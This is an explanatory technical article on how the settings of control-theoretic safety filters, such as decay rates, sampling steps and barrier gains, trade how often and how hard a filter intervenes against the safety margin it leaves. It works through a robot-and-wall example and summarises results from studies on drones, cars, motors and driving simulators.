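# How the settings of safety filters trade interventions against safety margin

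## What a safety filter does and what its settings control

A safety filter sits between a controller and the system it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes, passes the safe ones through and alters or replaces the others. Engineers add one when a controller works well but nobody can prove that it is safe, as is usually the case with neural networks, many hand-tuned controllers and human operators. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) describes filters on a four-legged robot, a semi-trailer truck, a robot arm in an industrial kitchen and a racing drone flown by a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one on an F-16 jet.

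Every safety filter has settings that determine how early and how often it intervenes, and how much safety margin remains when it does. Loosening them usually gives the controller more freedom to do its task but leaves the machine less margin for error.

### A robot and a wall

In this example, a small robot drives straight towards a wall. Its state is the set of facts that determine what it can do next. If the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly, its state is its distance from the wall. An action is one speed command. The nominal controller chooses actions to carry out the task, and the filter checks them. Here, the controller commands 1 metre per second forwards at every distance.

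The safe set contains every state the designer allows, which here means every position up to the wall. The safety margin, h, is a number computed from the state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For this robot, h is the distance left to the wall.

Forward invariance is the guarantee that a system which starts in the safe set never leaves it. A theorem Nagumo proved in 1942 shows that we can establish this by checking only the boundary of the set, rather than every possible future. Wherever h is zero, it must not be decreasing. For the robot, this means it must not be moving forwards when it touches the wall. The guarantee applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover a real robot that rolls on a little after a stop command.

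A controller that does its task well is not necessarily safe. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) simulates a controller that reliably brings a pendulum upright. The pendulum started inside the safe set but left it on the way up.

Mass makes h harder to choose. A heavy robot moving at 2 metres per second, 10 centimetres from the wall, has not crashed yet, but ordinary brakes cannot stop it in time, so that state cannot belong to the safe set. h must therefore measure the distance that would be left after braking. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the safe set of a model car on a race track and found that the region of safe positions likewise shrinks away from the track edges as the speed rises.

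### Two ways to intervene

The simpler method is to switch controllers. The filter passes the nominal action until the margin falls to a threshold, which is zero in the most basic version, and then hands over to a backup controller. For the robot, the backup might stop or reverse. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a backup controller as one that brings the system, within a fixed time and without leaving the safe set, to a region where it can stay indefinitely.

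Switching at zero margin, with the largest possible safe set, gives the nominal controller as much freedom as any safe method can, but it also makes the motion rough. If the backup reverses the robot slightly, the nominal controller drives it forwards until the margin runs out again, and the commands flip back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Wabersich and colleagues reproduced this with a pendulum and a backup controller that ran for 0.01 seconds each time the filter triggered. Running the backup for longer would make the motion smoother, but the filter would then rarely use the nominal controller.

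The other method changes the nominal action as little as possible. At each instant the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one that also keeps the margin from shrinking too fast:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over permitted actions u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here x is the state, u_nom is the action the nominal controller proposes, ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under action u, and α is the decay rate, a setting that limits how fast the margin may shrink. A margin function is called a control barrier function, or CBF, if there is always a permitted action that satisfies the constraint. For many machines, ḣ depends linearly on the action and the permitted actions form a simple range, so the problem is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. Computers can solve small quadratic programs fast enough to run one at every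 control step.

For the robot, the filter in effect sets a speed limit that falls as the wall gets nearer. It passes any command below the limit and reduces a faster one to the limit. The correction grows gradually, whereas a switching filter would apply it all at once. The F-16 filter falls between the two. It mixes the operator's command with the backup's according to the margin, giving the operator full control deep inside the safe set and the backup full control at the boundary.

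### Four things "conservative" can mean

Engineers call a cautious filter conservative, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Wabersich and colleagues use the word for a filter whose safe set is needlessly small. In *AnySafe* (2025), a study of a robot sweeping objects across a surface, the more conservative filter is the one that activates sooner and stays further from failure. Alan and colleagues worry about conservativeness because it degrades performance. At least four quantities are in play:

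- How often the filter acts. This is the intervention rate, the share of time steps or requests in which the filter changes or blocks the proposed action.
- How strongly it acts, meaning the size of the gap between the proposed action and the applied one.
- How much margin remains, for instance the smallest value of h during a run.
- What the task loses, in time, accuracy or failed jobs.

A calculation with the robot shows how these can differ. Suppose the robot has mass and rolls towards the wall at 1 metre per second, and the nominal controller commands no braking. A filter that starts to brake 25 centimetres from the wall must decelerate the robot at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. A filter that starts at 1 metre needs only 0.5 metres per second squared, for two seconds. If both run ten times a second, the late filter intervenes in 5 steps and the early one in 20, at a quarter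 of the force. Both robots stop exactly at the wall, so the final margin is the same. The loss to the task is 0.75 seconds, because the robot that brakes early takes 2 seconds over the last metre instead of 1.25.

A filter can act more often but more gently by spreading the same change of speed over more steps. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) measured this with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group drove with a last-resort filter that took over completely at the boundary of the safe set, another with a smooth filter that made the smallest sufficient change to the driver's input, and a third with no filter. Both filters used the same learned estimate of danger, so they differed only in how they intervened. The smooth filter acted during 30.3% of driving time and the last-resort filter during 19.7%, but the average change to the driver's input was 0.184 with the smooth filter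 and 0.305 with the last-resort filter. Drivers reported a stronger sense of control with the smooth filter, even though it intervened more often. Lap times did not differ significantly, and neither did the rate of crashes and off-track incidents between the two filters.

The pattern also appears without a human in the loop. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, 2023) flew a small drone whose nominal controller kept steering it past the edge of its allowed space. The standard filter minimised only the next correction, while the modified filter minimised the corrections over the next ten steps together. The modified filter intervened in 194 of 497 steps, compared with 76 for the standard one, but its average largest correction was 0.30 metres instead of 0.46. Corrections were measured in metres because the commands were target positions. The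 modified filter also reduced the drone's wobble near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

A filter that intervenes often can still make large corrections. In the same experiments, a filter with a penalty on rapid changes of command intervened in 299 steps, more than any other, but its largest correction averaged 0.44 metres, barely smaller than the standard filter's. Its extra interventions smoothed the commands everywhere, including where the drone was in no danger. The ten-step filter's largest corrections were smaller because its early corrections made large later ones unnecessary.

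The intervention count also depends on how large a correction must be to count. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues counted a step only if the correction was at least a tenth of the applied command. A lower threshold would have given higher rates for the same flights, so intervention rates from different papers are hard to compare.

A small correction can also leave little safety margin. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports tests in which the hazard depended on where a robot held its payload. The tests varied the filter's response while keeping the trigger and its margin fixed. The two strategies that changed the robot's command least left considerably more hazard than retreating did, with no measurable gain in task success, because an action close to the original one can leave the payload close to the boundary. Retreating also preserved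 much more task success than holding still, so the choice of response matters even when the filter triggers at the same point.

A small correction now can also lead to a large total correction later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) compares two filters in simulations of a quadrotor flying past two obstacles. Both filters used the same margin function and decay rate, but one made the standard smallest change, while the other also used a learned estimate of how much correction each action would make necessary later. Over 100 starting positions, the learned estimate reduced the average total correction, measured as a sum of squares, from 200.5 to 101.3, and every run stayed safe and reached the goal. In the case that the paper follows in detail, the standard filter passed the first command unchanged because it satisfied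 the constraint. The other filter changed it, and the smallest clearance from an obstacle rose from 0.062 to 0.217 metres. Acting earlier therefore gave more margin with less total correction. This gain was shown for only one obstacle layout and one nominal controller, whose behaviour the filter could anticipate, but it shows that the decay rate alone does not determine the outcome.

Foresight can reduce a filter's interventions only so far, and Wabersich and colleagues calculated the approximate limit for their pendulum. They gave an idealised filter the full list of future commands, several of them unsafe. It overrode the commands for about the first 1.8 seconds of the ten-second run and left the rest unchanged. The practical filters kept intervening for much longer. No real filter has the full list of future commands, least of all when the nominal controller is a person.

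Task loss is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) reports simulations in which a pilot shared control with an automatic assistant that developed faults. The filter was active between 67% and 100% of the time in the fault scenarios. Tracking error stayed within 14% of what the pilot achieved alone, whereas without the filter the faults made it 8% to 77% worse. In the most aggressive fault, the filtered system tracked 13% better than the unassisted pilot. The filter intervened often because the assistant was faulty, and blocking the assistant's commands helped the task. An intervention rate therefore depends on both the controller and the filter, and is little help in judging either one alone.

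A filter can look safer than another merely because it intervenes more, so a fair comparison has to hold some of these quantities constant. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studies filters for adaptive cruise control, compares only pairs of filters whose intervention rates differ by at most half a percentage point and whose correction sizes differ by at most 10%. These limits excluded eight of the 48 candidate pairs.

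### The settings

Five settings do most of the work in what follows:

- The decay rate limits how fast the margin may shrink as the system nears the boundary; it is the one adjustment that Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, give the engineer who commissions an electric motor.
- The switching threshold is the margin at which the backup controller takes over.
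- The disturbance term adds margin for the ways in which the real machine departs from its model.
- The probability level is the chance of error that the designer accepts when the margin is only an estimate.
- The classifier threshold is the score at which a guardrail blocks a request.

A guardrail is a filter on the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model, usually a classifier that gives each item a risk score and blocks it when the score passes a cut-off. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes building such filters the way control engineers do, with a monitor, a fallback and a rule for intervening. However, a typical guardrail relies on a learned estimate of harm and has no measured distance to a hazard such as a wall.

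## The decay rate of the safety margin

The rule ḣ ≥ −αh lets the margin shrink, but no faster than α times the margin that remains. With a decay rate of α = 1 per second, a robot 10 metres from a wall may approach at up to 10 metres per second, and a robot 1 metre away at up to 1 metre per second. A robot at the wall may not move any closer, which is Nagumo's condition again.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes several older, stricter rules that required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which amounts to α = 0. A robot under such a rule could never move closer to the wall. An early rule that did allow an approach, ḣ ≥ −h, is the special case α = 1.

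### The exponential bound

The rule limits the rate of change at each instant. To find out how much margin is left after some time, multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [h e^(αt)] = (ḣ + αh) e^(αt) ≥ 0

The bracketed quantity never decreases, so it never falls below its starting value, h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

The margin therefore takes at least 0.69/α seconds to halve, which is 0.69 seconds for α = 1 and 0.17 seconds for α = 4. Exponential decay never reaches zero, so every positive α keeps the system inside the safe set, as long as the model is right and a permitted action exists. In the model, α sets only how quickly the system may use up its margin, but on a real machine the remaining margin also has to cover the effects of anything the model left out.

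Outside the safe set, a larger α makes the rule stricter instead of looser. There h is negative, so −αh is positive and the margin must rise at least that fast. Suppose the boundary is a painted line instead of a wall, and a gust pushes the robot 10 centimetres over it. With α = 1 the robot must move back at 10 centimetres per second or more, and with α = 4 at 40 or more. Ames and colleagues count this forced return towards the set as a practical benefit, since noise and modelling errors can push a real system over the boundary.

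### The robot and the wall

Suppose the robot without mass starts 10 metres from the wall and its nominal controller always commands 2 metres per second forwards. The margin is the robot's distance d from the wall, which shrinks at the robot's speed u, so the rule becomes u ≤ αd. The filter outputs the smaller of 2 and αd.

The same condition can be written d/u ≥ 1/α, which means that the robot must always be at least 1/α seconds from the wall at its current speed. That is one second for α = 1 and a quarter of a second for α = 4.

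With α = 1, the filter first acts 2 metres from the wall, after the robot has covered 8 metres in 4 seconds. The remaining distance then decays as 2e^(−t) and reaches 5 centimetres after another ln 40 ≈ 3.7 seconds. With α = 4, the filter first acts half a metre from the wall, after 4.75 seconds, and the remaining distance decays four times as fast.

| | α = 1 per second | α = 4 per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
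| Distance at which the filter first acts | 2 m | 0.5 m |
| Time to come within 5 cm of the wall | 7.7 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of that time with the filter active | 48% | 11% |
| Delay compared with no filter | 2.7 s | 0.35 s |
| Distance left after 6 seconds | 27 cm | 3 mm |
| Deceleration when the filter first acts | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

The looser setting saves more than two seconds and intervenes far less. But the robot spends the last part of the run millimetres from the wall, and it slows down four times as sharply, which a heavier machine might not be able to do.

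The percentages depend on where the run ends. The controller always commands 2 metres per second, so once the filter becomes active it stays active. If the run ends at 1 centimetre instead of 5, the percentages rise to 57% and 17%. An intervention rate for a decay rate therefore means little without the length and end point of the run.

The bound is also only a minimum, because filters that satisfy the same rule can keep different margins. In *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, Krstic (2021) takes the same one-dimensional system with α = 1 and derives a filter that doubles every correction the standard one makes. This makes the filter optimal for an objective summed over the whole run instead of at each instant. With the doubled correction, the robot above slows towards a stop 1 metre from the wall and never gets closer, whereas the standard filter, with the same decay rate, lets it approach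 the wall itself.

### The sampled rule

Filters run on computers that issue a new command at fixed intervals, so many papers state the rule for one interval at a time:

h(next) ≥ (1 − s) h(now)

Here s is the largest share of the margin that the system may lose in one step. After k steps, at least (1 − s)^k of the starting margin remains. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) states this bound and notes that even s = 1 preserves forward invariance.

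At s = 1 the rule becomes h(next) ≥ 0. The system may use up its whole margin in one step, and the filter intervenes only when the next step would cross the boundary. If the robot's filter runs every 50 milliseconds, the robot covers 10 centimetres per step at full speed, so the filter does not intervene until less than 10 centimetres remain.

When s is close to 0, the margin can grow but can hardly shrink. At s = 0.001, the filter would cut the robot's speed to 0.2 metres per second at the start, 10 metres from the wall. It would then intervene at every step, and the robot would need almost four and a half minutes to come within 5 centimetres of it.

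In the wall example, the robot eventually uses up nearly all of its margin at any setting, because the controller never stops pushing it towards the wall. A vehicle that only has to pass an obstacle moves towards it for a limited time, so a slow decay can leave margin unused. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) shows this in simulation with a controller that plans several steps ahead. With a plain distance constraint, which corresponds to s = 1, the path always touched the edge of the obstacle. With the sampled rule, the vehicle kept a distance that depended on s and turned away earlier at smaller values. When the controller planned 5 steps ahead with s = 0.25, the vehicle began its turn much like it did with 7 steps and the plain constraint, so a slower decay can partly replace planning further ahead.

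### Converting between s and α

Suppose the continuous rule holds throughout one sampling period of length Δt. The exponential bound then guarantees that the system keeps at least a share e^(−αΔt) of its margin over that period. Setting this equal to 1 − s gives

s = 1 − e^(−αΔt), or α = −ln(1 − s)/Δt

As the formula shows, s has no physical meaning without the sampling period. A loss of 5% per step is slow at 20 steps per second and very fast at several thousand. The table converts settings from the quadrotor simulation by Autenrieb and colleagues and from the Bosch study by Wabersich and colleagues, which sampled a simulated car every 50 milliseconds and a real motor every 150 microseconds.

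| System | Sampling period | s | Equivalent α | Shortest time for the margin to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car steering (simulated) | 50 ms | 0.05 | 1.03 per second | 0.68 s |
| Car steering (simulated) | 50 ms | 0.1 | 2.11 per second | 0.33 s |
| Quadrotor (simulated) | 150 ms | 0.2 | 1.49 per second | 0.47 s |
| Electric motor (test bench) | 150 µs | 0.2 | 1,488 per second | 0.47 ms |

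The quadrotor and the motor have the same s, but the motor's filter lets the margin shrink a thousand times as fast because it samples a thousand times as often. If the motor used the car's s = 0.05, its equivalent α would be 342 per second, compared with 1.03 for the car. An α of 1 per second on the motor would require an s of about 0.00015. Changing a filter's sampling period while keeping the same s therefore changes the decay rate.

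Some papers use a simpler conversion. *MPC-CBF with Adaptive Safety Margins for Safety-critical Teleoperation over Imperfect Network Connections* (2024) approximates ḣ by the change in h over one step, which leads to s ≈ αΔt. This is close to the exact formula when s is small. With α = 1 per second and a step of 50 milliseconds, the approximation gives s = 0.05 and the exact formula gives 0.0488. The difference grows with s. For a filter with s = 0.5 on the motor, α is 4,621 per second by the exact formula and 3,333 by the approximation. At s = 1 the exact formula gives an infinite rate, which is correct for a rule that allows the whole margin to vanish in one step.

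The conversion also assumes that the continuous rule is satisfied at every moment, whereas a computer checks it once per step and then keeps the command fixed until the next. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) points out that such a filter certifies only the instant it runs, so the system can leave the safe set before the next check.

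For example, suppose the wall robot uses α = 4 and a filter that runs every 300 milliseconds. At 40 centimetres from the wall, the rule permits 1.6 metres per second. Holding that speed until the next check would carry the robot 48 centimetres, so it hits the wall even though it obeyed the rule at every check. The sampled rule with the matching s of 0.70 would have limited it to 28 centimetres.

The sampled rule also has a gap, because it constrains h only at the sampling instants. This doesn't matter for this simple robot, since the distance changes steadily between two checks. But a machine that follows a curved path or passes the corner of an obstacle could be safe at both ends of a step and unsafe in the middle. Autenrieb and colleagues proved that their quadrotor model keeps clear of the obstacles throughout each step. In the flight they describe in detail, the smallest clearance between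 samples was only 2 millimetres below the smallest clearance at the samples.

### The same symbol for opposite settings

Papers use different notation for these settings, which can mislead readers. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) writes the sampled rule as h(next) ≥ αh(now). Here α is the share of the margin that the system must keep, so it equals 1 − s. A larger α is therefore stricter, from 0 at the loosest to 1 at the strictest, whereas in the continuous rule a larger α is looser.

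"α = 0.2" could be a continuous decay rate or a share of the margin per step. In the pendulum example by Alan and colleagues, α is 0.2 per second, so the margin needs at least 3.5 seconds to halve. In the notation of Cosner and colleagues, α = 0.2 would let the system lose 80% of its margin in a single step. Units distinguish the two, because a continuous rate is a number per second and a share per step has no unit. The units don't show whether a share is the share lost or the share kept, so the reader has to check the inequality.

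### Decay rates that vary with the margin

For the wall robot, a constant α sets both the distance at which the filter starts to act and the pace of the final approach. An engineer therefore cannot choose a value that makes the filter act early and also lets the robot finish its approach quickly.

The general rule replaces αh with a function of h:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The function must be continuous, equal zero at h = 0 and increase strictly with h. Mathematicians call this a class-K function. If the rate is constant, its graph is a straight line. Most existing work uses this linear form, according to *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design via Sum-of-Squares* (2025). In Simulink, a commercial tool, users can set a power as well as a factor, according to MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*.

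Three functions for the wall robot show the effect of the curve's shape. Each allows 2 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, so all three filters first act at the same point.

| Speed limit at distance d | Limit at 4 m | Limit at 0.5 m | Time from 2 m to 5 cm | Deceleration when the filter first acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic, 0.5d² | 8 m/s | 0.125 m/s | 39 s | 4 m/s² |
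| Linear, d | 4 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 3.7 s | 2 m/s² |
| Square root, √(2d) | 2.8 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.7 s | 1 m/s² |

The quadratic function allows a robot to move faster far from the wall, but then makes it brake hard and crawl. The square root starts restricting a fast robot further out but lets it finish the approach quickly. Its speed limit matches that of a robot braking steadily at 1 metre per second squared and stopping at the wall. Dividing each limit by the distance d gives the decay rate at that distance. At 10 centimetres, the rate is 0.05 per second for the quadratic function, 1 for the linear one and about 4.5 for the square root.

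The square root's rate keeps growing as the robot nears the wall, so no constant α permits this steady braking all the way. Even α = 4 would interfere over the last 12.5 centimetres. A constant rate can therefore rule out safe approaches. The general rule is less restrictive. Ames and colleagues report that, for a bounded safe set and under a mild condition on h, if any controller can keep the system inside the set, then h satisfies the rule for some class-K function, though this function may not be a straight line.

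*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) compared the same three shapes in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. A car at 20 metres per second started 100 metres behind another at 13.89 and had to stay at least 10 metres away, so the margin started at 90 metres. The car's controls set its force, not its speed, so the rule needed two class-K functions in sequence, one for the distance and one for how fast the distance may change. In the square-root version, only the second function was a square root.

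In the first comparison, the square-root constraint was active from the start, and the quadratic one became active last but then tended to need harder braking. In a later run with different multipliers, the margin after 15 seconds was 1.9 centimetres with the square-root constraint, 4.1 centimetres with the linear one and 15.7 metres with the quadratic one. After 20 seconds, the first two margins were below a millimetre, and the quadratic one was still 13 metres.

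The three functions differed in scale as well as shape, with multipliers of 2 for the square-root function, 1 for the linear and 0.02 for the quadratic, so these margins do not isolate the effect of shape. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 2, the square-root function constrained the car so tightly that it never reached its desired speed. Still, the long-lasting gap is expected mathematically for a quadratic function, whose decay rate falls towards zero along with the margin.

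### The Bosch filter

All of this requires a margin function h, which is often hard to find. For many industrial systems, engineers can compute a control invariant set, in which every state has some permitted action that keeps the next state inside the set. A filter that only checks membership of this set has no setting to tune and acts at the boundary, like the sampled rule with s = 1. Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch turned such a set into a margin function, so that s can be adjusted.

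Their method applies to linear systems and convex sets, which are sets without dents or holes. The set must contain the system's resting point, which serves as the centre. For any state, the method finds the smallest scaled copy of the set that still contains that state. The scaling factor is called the Minkowski functional, and

h = 1 − scaling factor

The value of h falls from 1 at the centre, where the factor is 0, to 0 on the boundary, where the factor is 1. A state on the edge of the half-size copy has h = 0.5.

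The sampled rule requires the next state to lie within a scaled copy of the set. From h = 0.5, the scale is 0.525 for a filter with s = 0.05, 0.55 with s = 0.1, and 1 (the full set) with s = 1. For the common ways of describing a convex set, finding the closest action that meets this requirement is again a quadratic program.

The construction also guarantees that a permitted action exists for every s between 0 and 1. In a linear system, halving both the state and the action halves the next state. If some action keeps a state on the boundary inside the full set, half that action keeps the corresponding halfway state inside the half-size copy. The margin therefore never has to shrink. Because the set is computed with the actuator limits included, the modelled machine can supply the required action for any choice of s.

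The first test of tuning used a simulated car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, with a filter that ran every 50 milliseconds. The car had to stay within 0.3 metres of its intended path despite a constant, unsafe steering command. The safe set came from a predictive controller with a horizon of 80 steps, or 4 seconds. The test compared s = 0.05, which allowed the margin to halve over 5.6 metres of road, with s = 0.1, which allowed it to halve over 2.7 metres.

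Wabersich and colleagues describe the intervention at s = 0.05 as earlier and smoother, based on a plot of the trajectories. They don't report the intervention rate, the size of the corrections or the smallest margin. They did measure computing time, which was 5.95 milliseconds per step for the exact filter and 5.47 milliseconds for a version that replaced the exact margin with a neural network's estimate. The exact filter kept the car within its limits. The second version reproduced the intended behaviour, but its guarantee is weaker because an error in the estimate can let the system settle slightly outside the safe set.

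The second test used a real electric motor turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute. The state was two currents, the actions were two voltages, and the filter had 150 microseconds for each step. The engineers solved the quadratic program in advance for every possible situation, which gave 127 regions with a simple formula for each, so during operation the filter only had to find the right region and apply its formula. One second into the run, the desired voltages jumped, and the engineers recorded the response for values of s from 0.2 to 1.

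This study also measures the timing but only plots the effect of s. The average computation time ranged from 14.5 microseconds at s = 1 to 23.7 microseconds at s = 0.5, and the calculated worst case was 28.04 microseconds. In the plots, the filter intervenes earlier and more smoothly as s falls, and at s = 1 it behaves like the plain boundary check. This trend agrees with the mathematics, but the study does not quantify how much smoothness or margin a given reduction in s adds, or how much it reduces the motor's performance.

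The bench test did not cover recovery from outside the safe set, because another control loop kept the motor's currents inside it. A simulation of five linked pendulums tested recovery by starting them outside the set with random commands. It used s = 0.3 with steps of 0.1 seconds, equivalent to an α of about 3.6 per second. In the runs shown, the filter brought the pendulums back into the set. To do this, it needed a safe set 10% smaller than the one the engineers had computed, and the smaller set also makes the filter more restrictive in normal operation.

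## When a loose gain demands more braking than the machine has

The wall robot in the previous section reached any commanded speed instantly, so every decay rate kept it safe in the model. A robot with mass can only command an acceleration, so its speed changes gradually. A large decay rate can let such a robot get so close to the wall while moving so fast that the rule requires more braking than its brakes can supply.

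### A second margin for a robot with mass

Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed of approach and b the deceleration from the brakes. The margin h = d shrinks at the rate v, so the rule ḣ ≥ −αh becomes v ≤ αd. This speed limit does not depend on b, so braking at a given instant does not change whether the robot meets the limit at that instant, and a filter cannot use the rule to choose an action.

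Engineers get round this by treating the unused part of the speed limit as a margin of its own. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, work this out for an object approaching a wall. They define

h₂ = ḣ + α₁h = α₁d − v

and apply the decay rule again, with a second decay rate:

ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂h₂

Braking affects h₂ directly, because the rate of change of h₂ is b − α₁v. Substituting this gives the constraint that the filter enforces:

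b ≥ (α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂d

A margin function that needs this extra step is a second-order barrier. Engineers usually call its two decay rates gains. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, which repeats the step until the action appears.

The guarantee now depends on speed as well as position. A robot that starts short of the wall will keep to both conditions if it starts with v ≤ α₁d. The guarantee does not cover a robot that starts faster than that.

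Moon and colleagues simulate gains of 4.5 and 0.5 per second. The constraint depends only on the sum and product of the gains, so swapping the gains leaves every command unchanged, but it changes which starting states the guarantee covers. For a robot 2 metres from the wall, the guarantee covers speeds up to 9 metres per second if α₁ is 4.5, but only up to 1 if α₁ is 0.5. The wider guarantee requires much stronger brakes, and the simulation sets no limit on braking.

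### How much braking the rule can demand

With equal gains, the constraint is

b ≥ 2αv − α²d

At a given speed, the required braking rises as the robot gets closer. The closest it may be at speed v is d = v/α, where it is exactly at its speed limit. Substituting that distance gives

b ≥ 2αv − αv = αv

Differentiating the speed limit v = αd gives the same result, because a robot that follows it slows down at the rate αv. If the brakes can supply at most b_max and the robot never exceeds v_max, the filter can always satisfy its constraint only if

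α ≤ b_max / v_max

A robot that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and has a top speed of 2 metres per second can therefore use a gain of up to 2.5 per second. Halving the top speed would double the maximum gain. If the two gains differ, the second cancels out in the same derivation, and the required deceleration is α₁v.

This limit is stricter than the physical one. A robot braking steadily at b_max stops within v²/(2b_max), so from a distance of v/α it can still stop as long as αv is no more than 2b_max. If the gain is 4 and the robot is half a metre from the wall at 2 metres per second, steady braking at 4 metres per second squared would stop it at the wall, but the rule requires 8. An exponential approach brakes hardest at the start and then eases off, so its peak braking is higher than steady braking over the same distance. If αv exceeds 2b_max, the rule allows states from which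 the robot will hit the wall even at full braking.

Many approaches to an obstacle require much less braking than the worst case. A robot that arrives from far away at constant speed first triggers the filter at d = 2v/α, twice the minimum distance for that speed. If it then brakes exactly as much as the constraint requires, its deceleration after t seconds is α²v·t·e^(−αt), which peaks at αv/e, or about 37% of αv. With a gain of 2 and a speed of 5 metres per second, braking starts 5 metres from the wall and peaks at 3.7 metres per second squared, compared with 10 in the worst case. A robot that turns towards a nearby obstacle does not have this extra distance to brake in.

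### Candidate and valid barriers

A candidate barrier is a smooth function, such as h = d, that is negative wherever there is a collision. It is valid if, at every state in the set it describes, some action within the machine's limits satisfies the rule. The theorem that guarantees forward invariance requires a valid barrier, so it does not apply when the gain is above b_max/v_max, although the filter still runs and usually finds an action.

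Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that robotics papers often skip this check. Papers that skip it guarantee only that a system is safe if some controller keeps it safe. In Kim's extreme example, a robot is at the wall and heading into it at the speed of light, with brakes that can slow it by only 1 metre per second squared. The robot's position is still allowed, so a theorem that assumes a safe controller exists would count the robot as safe.

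When the check fails, the fault may lie in the safe set or in how the designer described it. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, simulate a robot with mass in a corridor, using gains of 4 and barriers based only on position. At some point no permitted action satisfied the constraint. Raising the gains to 8 made the problem solvable again only briefly, and the robot left the corridor. Maximum braking from the start did not keep it inside either, so changing the gain could not have helped, because the set contained states from which no action could keep the robot in the corridor.

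Lin and colleagues repaired the set by subtracting the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b_max)

Under full braking this margin stays constant, so some action is permitted for every positive decay rate α. The decay rate determines only how early the robot starts to brake, as it did for the robot without mass. A robot moving at 5 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop, and a decay rate of 4 makes the filter act 1.25 metres earlier than that.

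Another example from the same paper shows that a decay rate can be too small as well as too large. The set is sound, since the actuators can hold the system at the boundary. But the system drifts outwards from its centre, and in part of the interior a small decay rate requires more braking than the actuators can provide. Doubling the rate fixes this, as does using a different margin function for the same set with a rate between the two.

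*Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attributes infeasibility to decay rates that are too small, while Kim warns that large ones make the rule harder to satisfy. The 2021 finding is consistent with the αv limit because it concerns a single state, where a larger rate always loosens the constraint. One metre from the wall at 2 metres per second, a gain of 2 demands 4 metres per second squared of braking, and a gain of 4 demands none. Kim's warning concerns all the states that the filter lets the robot reach. A gain of 4 also allows the robot to be half a metre from the wall at the same speed, where it demands 8 metres per second squared.

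### Kim's experiment

Kim tested the gains on a simulated robot with mass, which had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre area with ten round obstacles at random positions. The robot's radius was 0.25 metres and each obstacle's was 0.4 metres. The robot could accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and the filter ran every 10 milliseconds. Kim set both gains to the same value, from 1 to 5 per second, and the top speed to between 1 and 5 metres per second. Kim ran 100 trials with different starts and goals for each of the 25 combinations of gain and top speed.

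The table shows the percentage of trials with a collision. The number in brackets is the worst-case braking, αv at top speed, in metres per second squared. It should not exceed 5.

| Both gains | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% (1) | 0% (2) | 0% (3) | 0% (4) | 0% (5) |
| 2 | 0% (2) | 0% (4) | 0% (6) | 0% (8) | 0% (10) |
| 3 | 0% (3) | 31% (6) | 33% (9) | 32% (12) | 30% (15) |
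| 4 | 17% (4) | 68% (8) | 68% (12) | 63% (16) | 60% (20) |
| 5 | 50% (5) | 80% (10) | 82% (15) | 77% (20) | 74% (25) |

The limit correctly predicts whether a setting has collisions in 20 of the 25 cases. Three of the five mismatches are at a gain of 2 and top speeds of 3, 4 and 5 metres per second. The worst-case braking there is 6 to 10 metres per second squared, more than the robot had, yet it never collided. Long approaches could explain this, since they need gentler braking, with a peak of at most 3.7 even at 5 metres per second. The robot may also have rarely reached its top speed, because it needs 2.5 metres to accelerate to 5 metres per second and another 2.5 to stop, and ten obstacles leave little room for that. Rarely reaching top speed would also explain why the collision rate at a gain of 3 hardly changes between top speeds of 2 and 5 metres per second.

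These settings are still not valid in the one-dimensional model, even though 100 trials produced no collisions. Kim notes that trials can prove a setting invalid, by producing a collision, but cannot prove it valid.

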